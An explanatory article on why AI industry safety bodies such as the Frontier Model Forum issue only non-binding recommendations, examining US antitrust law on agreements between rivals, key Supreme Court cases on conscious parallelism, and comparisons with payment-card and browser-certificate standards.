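# Non-binding safety recommendations by AI industry bodies and antitrust law

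## Industry safety bodies and the law on agreements between rivals

Companies that build the most capable AI systems compete for customers, staff and investment, but they also work together on safety through industry safety bodies, sometimes called consortia. These bodies publish recommended practices for testing AI models and guarding against their misuse, which members can ignore without penalty. One reason the recommendations are non-binding is antitrust law, which protects competition between firms. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest US antitrust statute, forbids rivals to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not forbid them to choose the same practices independently. Non-binding recommendations appear to keep members within the law, though they also leave outsiders unsure whether any member has followed them.

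### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, a prominent industry safety body, on 26 July 2023. In their joint announcement (Anthropic, 2023), they described its purpose as the safe and responsible development of "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones. Its four objectives were to advance safety research, identify best practices for developing and deploying frontier models, share knowledge with governments and academics, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The founders asked applicants for membership to show a strong commitment to safety and a willingness to take part in joint projects, but did not ask them to promise to follow whatever practices the Forum identified.

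The Forum's remit has since narrowed. The first of the three mandates in Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* is to identify best practices and support the development of standards; the others are safety science and information sharing. The work now centres on large risks to the public, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Membership has grown to six, with Amazon and Meta joining the founders, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that SpaceXAI is not a member, nor are any startups or smaller developers. Besides writing documents together, the members support outside research through an AI Safety Fund, and in March 2025 the Forum announced that they had agreed to share information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, remarks that the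 public knows very little about how this agreement works.

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the usual category for trade associations. Member fees fund it, and representatives of the member companies sit on its operating board. The board is the most obvious antitrust issue because it brings direct competitors together. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, says members of trade associations are subject to the same rules as any other competitors. In its guidance on dealings with competitors, the FTC accepts that trade associations and standard-setting organisations are often harmless and often good for competition, but it sees a danger when participants stop acting independently.

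### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" in restraint of interstate or foreign trade (FindLaw, *15 U.S.C. § 1*). A plaintiff therefore has to establish both an agreement and a forbidden restraint of trade.

An agreement, in this sense, is a conscious commitment by two or more separate firms to a common scheme, whether or not it is written down. A firm that acts for its own reasons has not made an agreement. Neither have rivals that behave alike because each watches the others and expects them to go on as they are. Lawyers call this pattern, which is common in industries with few sellers, conscious parallelism, and it is lawful by itself. For example, one developer might hold back a model for a month of extra testing, and a second, after reading the news, might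 decide that it can now take a month for testing too. If they had settled the month between them beforehand, they would have had an agreement, though their conduct could look identical from the outside. Courts distinguish the two cases by looking for "plus factors", facts beyond the similar conduct that point to a commitment, such as a step that would have made no sense for a firm acting alone.

A restraint of trade is a limit on how firms compete, including what they charge, how much they produce, whom they serve or when they release a product. The Supreme Court settled long ago that only unreasonable restraints are illegal. A ban on all restraints would outlaw most commercial activity. Even two people who form a partnership stop competing with each other, as the FTC notes in its guide to the antitrust laws. Courts have two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

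Courts treat some agreements as unlawful without examining their effects. This per se rule covers price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets between competitors, and defendants cannot argue that their prices were fair or their motives good. In Felstead's AI example, two developers agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both can keep funding safety research, which is still price fixing despite its admirable purpose. The rule ordinarily also covers agreements to limit output, including limits on developing a product or making it available. Lawyers therefore worry much more about a joint decision by AI companies to delay their models than about a joint paper on how to test them.

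Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm an agreement does to competition against its benefits to competition. They ask what the agreement is, what harm it could do, and whether the firms reasonably needed it to achieve the benefit they claim. Most US antitrust cases are decided this way. A shared method of testing models might pass easily because it helps customers compare products. A lower risk of catastrophe for people who are not customers is harder to count as a benefit to competition, and the *Just Security* article warns that public safety arguments have not fared well even under this more flexible test.

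### Who can sue, and what a suit costs

The Justice Department enforces the Sherman Act directly through civil suits and criminal prosecutions, and it is the only enforcer that can prosecute criminally. A company convicted under Section 1 faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. The maximum fine can rise to twice the conspirators' gain or the victims' loss if either exceeds $100 million. Prosecutors usually bring criminal charges only for intentional and clear violations such as price fixing, so a group of AI companies that drew up safety rules in good faith and in public would have more reason to fear a civil case than a criminal one.

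The FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring civil antitrust cases. The FTC sues under the Federal Trade Commission Act rather than the Sherman Act. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair methods of competition", and the Supreme Court has held that any violation of the Sherman Act also violates this statute. State attorneys general may sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own states' antitrust laws. Private plaintiffs are businesses and individuals who say that an agreement injured them, and they bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC. The US government's contribution to the OECD's *Relationship Between Public and Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2015) counted 844 private cases in the federal courts in 2014, in a decade when the yearly figure ranged from under 500 to over 1,300.

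Congress gave private plaintiffs a strong incentive to sue by letting those who win recover treble damages, which are three times their proven loss, plus their lawyers' fees. Customers with small individual losses can combine in a class action. Members of a cartel are also jointly and severally liable, so each can be made to pay for the harm done by all. If customers prove that an unlawful agreement cost them $200 million, the judgment is $600 million plus fees, and they can collect all of it from a single member.

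The prospect of an antitrust suit can frighten a firm even if it believes it would win. Let *p* be its chance of losing, *D* the damages the plaintiffs could prove, before tripling, and *C* the cost of its own defence. Leaving aside the plaintiffs' fees, a suit costs the firm *C* + 3*pD* on average. A firm certain to win has *p* = 0 but still bears *C*, which includes handing over internal documents, having executives questioned under oath and possibly spending years under suspicion. The firm weighs this against only its own gain from cooperating, which may be modest for safety work because the worst risks of AI fall largely on people who have no dealings with the company. A general counsel who advises against a lawful safety agreement may therefore be giving the client sound advice. Felstead (2026) likewise argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the expense and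 reputational damage of a suit can deter cooperation that would have survived a challenge.

There is some evidence that this happens. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had taken a "fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, the practice of training a new model on the outputs of another developer's model. They had not discussed how to counter it. *Just Security*, which reports the testimony, adds that employees of leading developers often cite their in-house lawyers' concerns when speaking off the record. This evidence calls for some caution, because the article argues for a bill on which its writers' institute had advised the sponsors, and a company that doesn't want to cooperate with a rival can use antitrust as an excuse. The article also concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries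 may play a part. Still, antitrust is less likely to be only an excuse in the case of distillation, because all the members lose when outsiders copy their models.

Companies now have less official guidance on collaborating with competitors. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the general guidelines they had published on the subject in 2000. The two agencies opened a joint inquiry into possible replacements on 23 February 2026, according to American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*. By August they had issued no guidance on AI security. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department now intends to challenge proposed conduct, but the answer often takes months. A favourable letter or new guidelines would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

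### The argument for recommending

Against this background, the case for a safety body that recommends and does not require rests on four premises.

1. Section 1 reaches only agreements between separate firms.
2. A recommendation that each firm adopts on its own is not an agreement.
3. A binding safety commitment between rivals would carry serious legal risk.
4. Leaving adoption to each firm costs little safety.

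If all four premises hold, a body that binds its members takes on legal risk for almost no gain in safety, and it ought to publish recommendations instead. Two of the premises, that Section 1 requires an agreement and that a recommendation is not one, would show that the members are safe from a Section 1 claim. A reader can accept both and still doubt that the members have chosen well, because that conclusion also requires binding rules to be legally risky and recommendations to give up little safety.

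The claim that Section 1 covers only agreements is the least controversial, since the words of the statute support it. But the FTC Act also covers some practices that harm competition without fitting the Sherman Act's categories, so a firm that has made no agreement falls outside Section 1 but may still be liable under other antitrust law.

A firm adopts a practice unilaterally when it follows the practice for its own reasons and not in exchange for a rival's doing the same. Felstead (2025) considers developers who pause work on a dangerous model under public pressure, with no commitment to one another. He finds little antitrust concern, provided the pause is truly voluntary and there is no express or implied agreement. Members of a safety body discuss a practice, approve a text through a board on which they all sit, and then follow its recommendations. Whether each member decided alone is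 a question of fact, regardless of how the document is labelled.

Experts disagree about how much antitrust risk a binding commitment would carry, and the risk depends on what the commitment requires. The same paper ranks several designs for a pause. A contract in which developers promise each other to stop work when a model fails a safety test carries considerable risk, because it resembles a joint limit on output. A design in which each developer signs separately with the same outside auditor is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law. None of these designs is a promise to run a particular test before release, which would restrict output much less than a promise to stop and so ought to be safer.

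Some specialists think fears of antitrust liability are exaggerated, even for agreements to slow AI releases. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competing AI firms need special protection if they agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most rejected an exemption, often adding that guidance from the agencies would help. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation might address safety concerns under existing law. The opinions are short, unsigned and lack detailed legal analysis, but they show that a safety body cannot assume antitrust lawyers agree that binding rules are legally dangerous.

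The premise about safety is the weakest of the four where a practice is expensive. A binding rule can provide safety assurance, meaning justified confidence among rivals and the public that a firm follows a stated practice, but a recommendation may not. A developer that doubts its rivals will take a precaution has a reason to skip it too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, recalls the 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to halt training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory stopped, in his view because none could be confident that the others would follow. He also points out that the commitment, verification and consequences for defection needed to make a joint pause work would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

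Most of what a safety body recommends is far less demanding than a six-month halt. A developer may already have good reasons to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Customers ask about it, an accident would be ruinous, and the developer's own safety framework, the published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, may call for the test. In such cases, a well-written recommendation could achieve nearly as much as a rule. It is less likely to do so when following it means releasing a model later than a competitor does.

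## What the bodies publish and why it does not bind

The wording of a recommendation partly determines how much safety it adds, and AI industry bodies use soft wording. The Frontier Model Forum, Partnership on AI, the Coalition for Secure AI and MLCommons bring competing companies together to work on AI safety or security. Almost nothing they publish obliges a member to adopt a particular safety practice, but they rarely cite antitrust law as the reason.

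### The Frontier Model Forum's briefs and reports

The Frontier Model Forum's first series of briefs dealt with testing. One of them, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, introduces each group of practices with the words "We recommend". It advises developers to consult specialists in the danger they are testing for, to test the finished product as well as the underlying model, and to ask the model the same question in several ways, because a small change of wording can change the answer. Some of the advice is weaker. For example, testers "should consider" measuring marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what anybody could already do with a search engine. The Forum based these recommendations on interviews and workshops with safety experts at its member firms.

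A later brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, explains how a developer should write its own safety framework. The Forum offers it as a "preliminary consensus among member firms" and notes that "other approaches may emerge". Frameworks "should" define the thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and "may" list the company's arrangements for keeping to its own policy. The Forum is firmer about pauses. It says a framework should include a commitment to stop development or public release if the remaining risk is too high, and calls this a key requirement of the pledges AI companies made at a 2024 government summit in Seoul.

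The technical reports are closer to surveys than to advice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) covers three ways to find out whether a model is dangerous. A developer can compare it with an older model already judged safe, test it for a skill that attackers need but lack, or simulate a large part of an attack with and without the model's help. The Forum adds that any method that rigorously connects evidence to a conclusion about safety "may be equally valid". *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), also from the Forum, covers what level of risk to measure a new model against, a question on which the six members differed. Anthropic started from a fixed 2023 baseline, for example, while Meta asked whether a model made possible any outcome that existing tools did not. The Forum did not choose between these approaches. Its *Frontier AI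 Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) comes closer to a common rule, reporting an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biological capabilities.

None of this comes with a procedure for checking whether members follow it. The brief on safety frameworks leaves oversight to each firm and mentions only that later briefs may describe how outsiders could assess compliance. The word "antitrust" does not appear in the two briefs on testing and frameworks, the report on thresholds, or the Forum's membership terms. Nor do these four documents state that each member decides independently whether to follow the advice. This omission is strange if antitrust is the main worry, since such a sentence would be easy to add and useful to a member's defence lawyer.

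### Partnership on AI, the Coalition for Secure AI and MLCommons

Partnership on AI has a much broader membership, with universities, charities and media organisations alongside the companies. Partnership on AI (2025) counted 128 partners in 16 countries. Its main advice to developers, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, is a web tool. A developer selects the type of model and how it will be released, and receives a list of "baseline" practices, which the Partnership describes as "suggested minimum practices", and a list of more ambitious ones to follow "where applicable". For a narrow model that anyone can download, the baseline includes testing for harmful outputs before release. The more ambitious list adds trying to remove the model's safety features, as a hostile user might.

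Partnership on AI (2023) launched the guidance as "guidelines for voluntary action" and said it had designed the practices to be flexible because technology and regulation were changing quickly. The announcement does not mention antitrust. Experts from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI helped with the drafting, but companies do not control the organisation. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, and partners contribute to its decisions but "never individually dictate" them. Partnership on AI went beyond advice once, when it required companies that signed up to its separate framework on synthetic media, such as AI-generated video, to submit case studies of how they applied it. Outsiders can read these case studies, but the reporting requirement does not guarantee that the companies'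 practices were good.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) addresses threats such as model theft and the poisoning of training data. In its charter, CoSAI (2024) promised best practices, standardised frameworks, and a checklist and scorecard for firms to assess themselves. Members contribute their existing work at their own discretion. The charter requires no one to adopt anything and sets up no system of inspection, although CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* lists "uniform standards" across the industry as one of its aims. A governing board runs the project, and under OASIS's (2021) draft revision of the rules for such projects, the board's tasks include approving specifications.

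OASIS, the standards organisation that hosts CoSAI, supplies the antitrust policy that the charter lacks. OASIS's *Policies & Guidelines* lists antitrust guidelines among the terms of the membership agreement for open projects, which include CoSAI. The version for staff, OASIS's *Antitrust Guidelines*, bars any discussion of prices, territories or allocating customers, and reserves to each member the right to "independently design, develop" and market its own products. Of the four bodies' statements, this comes closest to saying that members decide for themselves. OASIS approved the guidelines in 2008, long before CoSAI existed, so they are evidence of how standards organisations usually protect themselves rather than of a particular concern about AI.

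MLCommons mostly publishes benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, including on safety. A benchmark lets developers measure a model but does not prescribe a response to a bad score. MLCommons' *Get Involved* directs companies joining a working group to a contributor licence agreement, which covers the work they contribute. MLCommons' concern with antitrust is clearest in its government filings. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* records that MLCommons reports membership changes in order to limit antitrust plaintiffs to their actual damages, instead of three times that amount, in the circumstances the Act specifies. It first filed in September 2020 and has kept its filings up to date since (Department of Justice, 2025). A body can use this protection whether or not its standards are mandatory.

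### Recommendations, membership terms, pledges and contracts

A recommendation from one of these bodies creates no obligation to anybody. A member may still have safety obligations, because the same practice can also appear in a condition of membership, a public pledge or a contract.

Conditions of membership are duties a firm owes to an industry body, which can refuse to admit the firm or expel it. The Frontier Model Forum's conditions have become more specific since 2023, when it asked for a strong commitment to safety. Under its *Membership* terms, a firm "must" publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of its models, show that it has a safety review process that may delay or suspend a release, and help to fund the Forum for at least three years. The Forum is evidently willing to impose duties, even on the sensitive subject of delayed releases. But the terms do not require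 members to follow the Forum's own briefs or set out what happens if a firm lets its reviews lapse after joining.

A company makes a pledge to the public or to a government. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum later counted twelve major developers that had published one. A rival generally can't sue over a broken pledge, but the FTC might if a company misled its customers by advertising a safety practice it did not follow. A company can agree with a recommendation and later change its mind, but it takes on some legal risk once it announces that it follows the recommended practice.

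Firms can enforce contractual duties to one another in court. Members of the Frontier Model Forum took on such duties in their information-sharing agreement, which covers flaws in models' protections, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The Forum calls the agreement voluntary, and firms do choose whether to sign it. But a firm that receives information under the agreement may use it only for specified safety and security purposes, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It is unclear whether a member that shares nothing is in breach.

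In the same 2026 brief, the Forum says it designed the legal and technical arrangements for sharing to protect intellectual property and ensure antitrust compliance. This is the only Forum document discussed here that links antitrust to the Forum's own work, and it concerns a signed agreement. The members still made an agreement, but dealt with the legal risk, presumably on their lawyers' advice, by keeping it narrow and restricting how they could use the information.

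### How much antitrust explains

Antitrust lawyers treat voluntary adoption as a form of protection. Under the antitrust annex to its bylaws, TM Forum (2023), a telecommunications industry body, "shall not compel or coerce any Member" to comply with a standard. W3C, which develops the main standards for the web, lists voluntary adoption in its *Antitrust and competition policy* (2024) among the features that make its work good for competition. LF Europe, the European arm of the Linux Foundation, likewise makes all its technical requirements voluntary in its antitrust policy. AI companies are also concerned about antitrust law. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the antitrust laws allow.

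AI industry bodies may keep their recommendations voluntary partly out of habit. The Department of Justice's *Contribution from the United States*, a paper on competition and intellectual property, describes American arrangements for promoting voluntary, open and balanced standards. A new body that borrows its rules from older bodies will end up with voluntary standards even if its board has not considered the Sherman Act.

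Antitrust law cannot be the whole explanation, because the payment card industry faces the same law and has a binding standard. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB, which compete with one another, published a common data security standard in 2004 and set up a council to maintain it two years later. The standard sets out how shops and payment processors must protect card numbers. The card networks enforce it, not the council. Each network requires the banks that handle card payments to make their merchants comply, and the banks write this duty into the merchants' contracts. Large merchants must undergo a yearly assessment, and smaller ones usually fill in a questionnaire. A merchant that fails to comply can face charges passed on by its bank and, in the worst case, lose the ability to take cards.

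The members of the CA/Browser Forum are browser makers and certificate authorities, the companies that issue the digital certificates that browsers use to confirm that a website is genuine. They vote on baseline requirements, written in mandatory language, which need the support of two-thirds of the voting certificate authorities and more than half of the voting browser makers. The Forum has no power to punish anyone, but each browser maker has its own policy on which authorities to trust, and trusts only those that comply with the requirements and undergo regular outside audits. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large authority, after a series of compliance failures. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced its own decision some weeks later.

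Browser makers have also imposed a rule after losing the vote on it. In 2019, a proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398 failed in the industry body because most certificate authorities opposed it. Early the next year, Apple announced that its products would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days. Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit, and the certificate authorities had to comply.

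These examples show that antitrust law does not always prevent rivals from writing mandatory standards, though they do not settle when such standards are lawful. They also differ from AI in two ways. First, neither standard governs whether a competitor may launch a new product, as an agreement to hold back a dangerous model would. Second, someone outside the regulated group can impose each standard, because shops need to accept cards and certificate authorities need browsers to trust them. An AI developer, by contrast, does not need a rival's permission to release a model. The nearest equivalent would be a large customer or cloud provider that wrote a recommended practice into its own contracts. Without one, a safety body would have trouble enforcing a mandatory rule even if its lawyers approved it.

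The Forum's own conduct also suggests that antitrust is only part of the explanation. The Forum is firmer about pauses than about most testing methods, perhaps because companies had already made commitments to governments about pauses. A lawyer worried mainly about Section 1 would want competitors to be most guarded on that subject, because a pause reduces output. The Forum's members also signed their information-sharing agreement only three months after the antitrust agencies withdrew their collaboration guidelines. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, quotes the agencies' view that the guidelines no longer gave "reliable guidance".

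### Other reasons to avoid binding rules

The Forum's most common explanation is that the science is immature. Its brief on testing points out that researchers agree little on how to measure AI safety. A fixed test could soon be obsolete, or could suit one company's models and not another's. This explains the gentle wording about methods well, and it is consistent with the membership terms, since a firm can publish guidelines and hold a safety review without better measurements. It explains the wording on disclosure less well. The Forum asks firms only to "consider committing" to sharing information about their risk assessments, but a company can report what it tested and found even if the test is crude. The Forum does have another reason for caution here, since publishing the details of a test can help people cheat on it or reveal dangerous information.

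Members also differ in size, business model and attitude to risk, so a text that all of them can accept may have to be vague. This is probably not the main cause, because the smaller and more uniform group uses the softer language. The Forum, with six members, calls alternative methods equally valid, while Partnership on AI, with well over a hundred partners, lists minimum practices. The difference may lie in who has the final say, since company representatives hold every seat on the Forum's board but only half the seats on the Partnership's. This comparison suggests that companies write softer rules when they are writing for themselves, though two organisations are too few to prove it.

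Fear of liability may also contribute. In a negligence case, an American court can admit an industry standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, even if the standard was voluntary, so calling a document a recommendation gives limited protection. A company with this fear would do better to keep the content vague, and it would object to the phrase "minimum practices", which an injured person's lawyer could quote against it. The Partnership used the phrase anyway. A body that only recommends a practice does not state what its members do, so nobody can accuse them of deception for breaking a promise. The Forum gives up some of this protection by requiring its members to publish their own guidelines.

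Lack of money is a poor explanation for why the Forum's recommendations do not bind, because its fees come from some of the richest companies in the world. Money might matter more for a body with many small members, but even that body could require the companies being inspected to pay outside assessors, as the payment card and digital certificate industries do.

The remaining explanation is that companies want to keep their freedom of action, and the frameworks they write on their own are good evidence for it. If antitrust law kept commitments soft, these frameworks should be much firmer than anything the companies publish together, because they involve no agreement with a rival. Many are more detailed, but three of them let the company out of commitments depending on what rivals did, according to the Forum's 2025 report on thresholds. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor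 released a comparable system without similar protection, provided that it announced the change and confirmed that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic could reconsider its required safeguards in similar circumstances, but promised to remain more cautious than the other developer. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

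A sceptic can read these clauses as excuses prepared in advance. They also make sense for a company that would accept an expensive precaution but does not want to bear the expense alone. Google argued that some measures lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. On either reading, changing antitrust law would not be enough to make the companies bind themselves. They would still want to know what their rivals were going to do. Google's sentence is also hard to reconcile with unilateral adoption, because competitors can infer from it that their own decisions could affect whether Google goes ahead.

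## Agreement and conscious parallelism

Suppose Google's rivals respond to the hint in its framework by adopting similar protocols, and Google then goes ahead with its own, without any of them having signed or promised anything. The first premise of the argument for recommending is correct that Section 1 reaches only agreements. But this protects firms less than it appears to, because a judge or jury can find an agreement without a document or a spoken promise. The Supreme Court worked out when they may do so in cases about films, cigarettes, weedkiller, televisions and telephones.

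### Agreements without a document

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939) is the oldest of these cases and the most worrying for an industry body. In July 1934, the manager of Interstate, a Texas cinema chain, sent a letter to eight film distributors. Interstate ran almost all the first-run cinemas in six Texas cities, and the distributors supplied about three-quarters of the best feature films shown in the country. The manager wanted the distributors to make the cheaper cinemas that showed the films later charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket, when most charged 15 cents or less. He also wanted them to bar those cinemas from showing Interstate's best films in a double bill. Every copy of the letter listed all eight distributors as addressees.

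The distributors accepted both demands in four of the cities, with one minor exception, and rejected them as a package everywhere else. The government had no witness to any agreement among them, but the Court inferred one. Each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal. Each risked losing the cheaper cinemas' business if it acted alone and could expect higher profits if they all acted together. The change was also a "radical departure" from the industry's past practice, and the Court found no persuasive innocent explanation for the distributors all picking the same cities. The Court also held it against the distributors that they called local managers to testify that they had acted independently, but not the senior executives who had made the decisions.

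The Court also held that the government did not need to prove any agreement among the distributors. Under this rule, competitors form a conspiracy when they knowingly accept an invitation to act together in a plan that necessarily restrains trade. A safety brief addressed to every member of an industry body somewhat resembles the Texas letter. But the Texas plan needed all the distributors to join, whereas a developer can find out whether its model is dangerous even if no rival runs the same test. The plan was also meant to make Interstate's competitors more expensive and less attractive. A recommendation that everybody delay their next model would be much closer to the letter than a recommendation about testing.

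The cigarette case depended on a pattern of dealing over many years. On 23 June 1931, during the Depression, Reynolds raised the list price of Camel cigarettes from $6.40 to $6.85 a thousand. American and Liggett, which together with Reynolds made 90% of the country's cigarettes, raised Lucky Strike and Chesterfield to the same price that day. Tobacco farmers were getting their lowest prices since 1905, so costs could not explain the increase. Reynolds's president called it an expression of courage and confidence, while American's president mentioned the chance to make some money. A jury found the companies guilty of conspiracy, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1946.

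Matching a rival's price can be sensible without any agreement. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Tobacco Co. v. United States*, Liggett's officials said they thought a rival's price increase was a mistake, but followed it so that the other two companies would not have more to spend on advertising. The rest of the evidence is harder to explain as imitation. None of the three companies would buy tobacco at an auction market unless the others were there, and they consulted each other about which towns deserved a market. When one announced a price increase and dealers tried to stock up on the other brands at the old price, the other companies refused to fill the orders until they had raised their own prices. The Court wrote that a conspiracy needs no formal agreement and that a jury can find one in a course of dealing that shows "a unity of purpose or a common design and understanding".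 The appeal was mainly about the separate offence of monopolisation, so the Court did not say how much of this evidence would have been enough on its own.

*Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp* (1954) established that knowingly copying a rival is not in itself a conspiracy, although the two earlier cases could have been read as holding that it was. The owner of the Crest, a new cinema six miles from the centre of Baltimore, asked each of the major distributors separately for first-run films. They all refused and kept those films for eight downtown cinemas. Courts had already found that the same companies had conspired over first runs elsewhere. The distributors told the jury that the Crest drew on an area less than a tenth the size of a downtown cinema's, and that a new film needed the publicity of a downtown opening. The jury believed them. The Crest's owner argued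 on appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court that the uniform refusals were such strong evidence of conspiracy that the judge should not have left the question to a jury.

The Court disagreed. A jury may treat parallel behaviour as evidence of an agreement, but the behaviour is not conclusive proof and is not an offence in itself. The holding is narrow, because the Court was upholding a verdict for the distributors and did not say that a verdict against them would have been wrong. In Baltimore, the distributors kept to an established policy that each could defend on commercial grounds whatever the others did, whereas in Texas they made a large change together that would have been risky for any of them alone.

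### How much evidence a plaintiff needs

The definition of an agreement as a conscious commitment to a common scheme comes from *Monsanto Co. v. Spray-Rite Service Corp.* (1984). Spray-Rite, a family business, sold Monsanto's weedkillers at a discount. Other distributors complained about its prices, and in 1968 Monsanto refused to renew its contract. A jury awarded Spray-Rite $3.5 million, which was tripled to $10.5 million. The U.S. Supreme Court said that complaints followed by a termination were not enough to prove a conspiracy, because distributors naturally complain about cheaper rivals and a manufacturer must be able to listen to them. The plaintiff also needed evidence that tended to exclude the possibility of independent action.

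Spray-Rite won anyway because it had such evidence. A Monsanto manager testified that the company had warned price-cutting distributors that they would not get enough of a new weedkiller unless they charged the suggested price. When one distributor refused, Monsanto complained to the distributor's parent company, which told the distributor to comply, and the distributor informed Monsanto that it would. A distributor that only charges the suggested price has not necessarily agreed to anything. According to a footnote in the judgment, quoted in *Proof of a Vertical Conspiracy under Monsanto*, the plaintiff must show that the distributor communicated its agreement and that the manufacturer had sought it. The case involved a supplier and its distributors, but the Supreme Court has since applied the same test to competitors.

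In *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a plaintiff whose conspiracy claim makes no economic sense needs more persuasive evidence than usual to avoid summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial if the evidence is too weak. American television makers had accused 21 Japanese or Japanese-controlled companies of a twenty-year plot to drive them out of business, partly by selling televisions in the United States at a loss. The holding helps AI developers if the safeguard they all adopt only costs them money, since they would have had no commercial motive to conspire. It helps less with a joint slowdown, the subject of the 2026 lawsuit over AI companies' pledges, because firms that slow down together may save on computing without losing customers to each other.

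In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to suggest an agreement, not just facts consistent with one. Telephone customers had sued four regional companies that together controlled at least 90% of local service, alleging that all four had obstructed new competitors and stayed out of one another's territory. The head of one company had remarked that entering a neighbour's market might be a way to make a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Court ordered the case dismissed because each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, and former monopolists could be expected to stay in their own territories.

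The Court acknowledged that cost was part of its reasoning in *Twombly*. If a complaint survives, the case moves to discovery, in which the parties demand documents and testimony from each other. Discovery can account for up to 90% of the cost of a lawsuit when the parties use it heavily, and many defendants would pay to settle a weak claim at that point. *Twombly* therefore matters even to a developer that is confident of winning, because dismissal before discovery could spare it most of its legal bill.

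### Five developers and one threshold

Courts decide whether parallel conduct suggests an agreement by looking for plus factors. For AI companies, the most relevant case on these factors is *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015), because it was decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where all six members of the Frontier Model Forum have their headquarters. The defendants included a trade association, five manufacturers (among them Fender, Gibson and Yamaha), and Guitar Center, which made nearly a third of US retail sales of musical instruments. Between 2004 and 2009, each manufacturer adopted a policy setting the lowest price at which shops could advertise its guitars. Buyers alleged that the manufacturers had agreed among themselves to adopt these policies, and offered six plus factors as evidence. The court rejected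 all six by two votes to one.

To apply the same factors to AI, suppose an industry body publishes a brief recommending that developers test each new model before release for how much it would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The brief also suggests that developers add safeguards before releasing a model if volunteers using it do twice as well on a harmless substitute task as volunteers using a search engine. Within three months, five competing developers write this threshold into their safety frameworks. None of them has made any promise, and the body cannot penalise a member that ignores the brief.

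A common motive is the easiest factor to allege and the least useful for proving agreement. The Ninth Circuit observed that any firm that thinks it could make more money by raising prices has a motive to reach an agreement with its competitors. The five developers share a motive to avoid a catastrophe and the regulation that would follow, but each would have that motive even if the others did not exist.

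Action against self-interest is stronger evidence of agreement. The court accepted that an extreme step can suggest a prior agreement if it would have been too dangerous for a reasonable firm to take alone. It did not think the guitar makers had taken such a step, because their largest customer was pressing them to adopt the policies and offering to buy in volume if they did. The biological test takes each developer some staff time and perhaps a few weeks. A company that already tests its models and has promised a government that it will publish thresholds gives up little by adopting this test.

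The guitar makers adopted their policies over about three years, which the court considered far too slow to look coordinated. It contrasted this with a text-messaging case in which four companies with 90% of the market all at once replaced their varied price structures with a uniform one, then raised prices by a third. Three months is much closer to the timing in the text-messaging case, and an identical threshold is more suspicious than a similar one. This coincidence would be a plaintiff's best evidence if the published brief did not explain both the date and the number.

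The plaintiffs also relied on an investigation by the FTC, which had accused the trade association of letting competitors discuss prices and profit margins at its events. The association settled without admitting anything. The Ninth Circuit gave the investigation little weight because the FTC had brought its case under the FTC Act, which does not require an agreement, and had not alleged that any companies had made one. No agency is investigating the five developers. A criminal investigation for conspiracy under the Sherman Act would be more damaging, and the plaintiffs' best precedents all involved criminal investigations of that kind.

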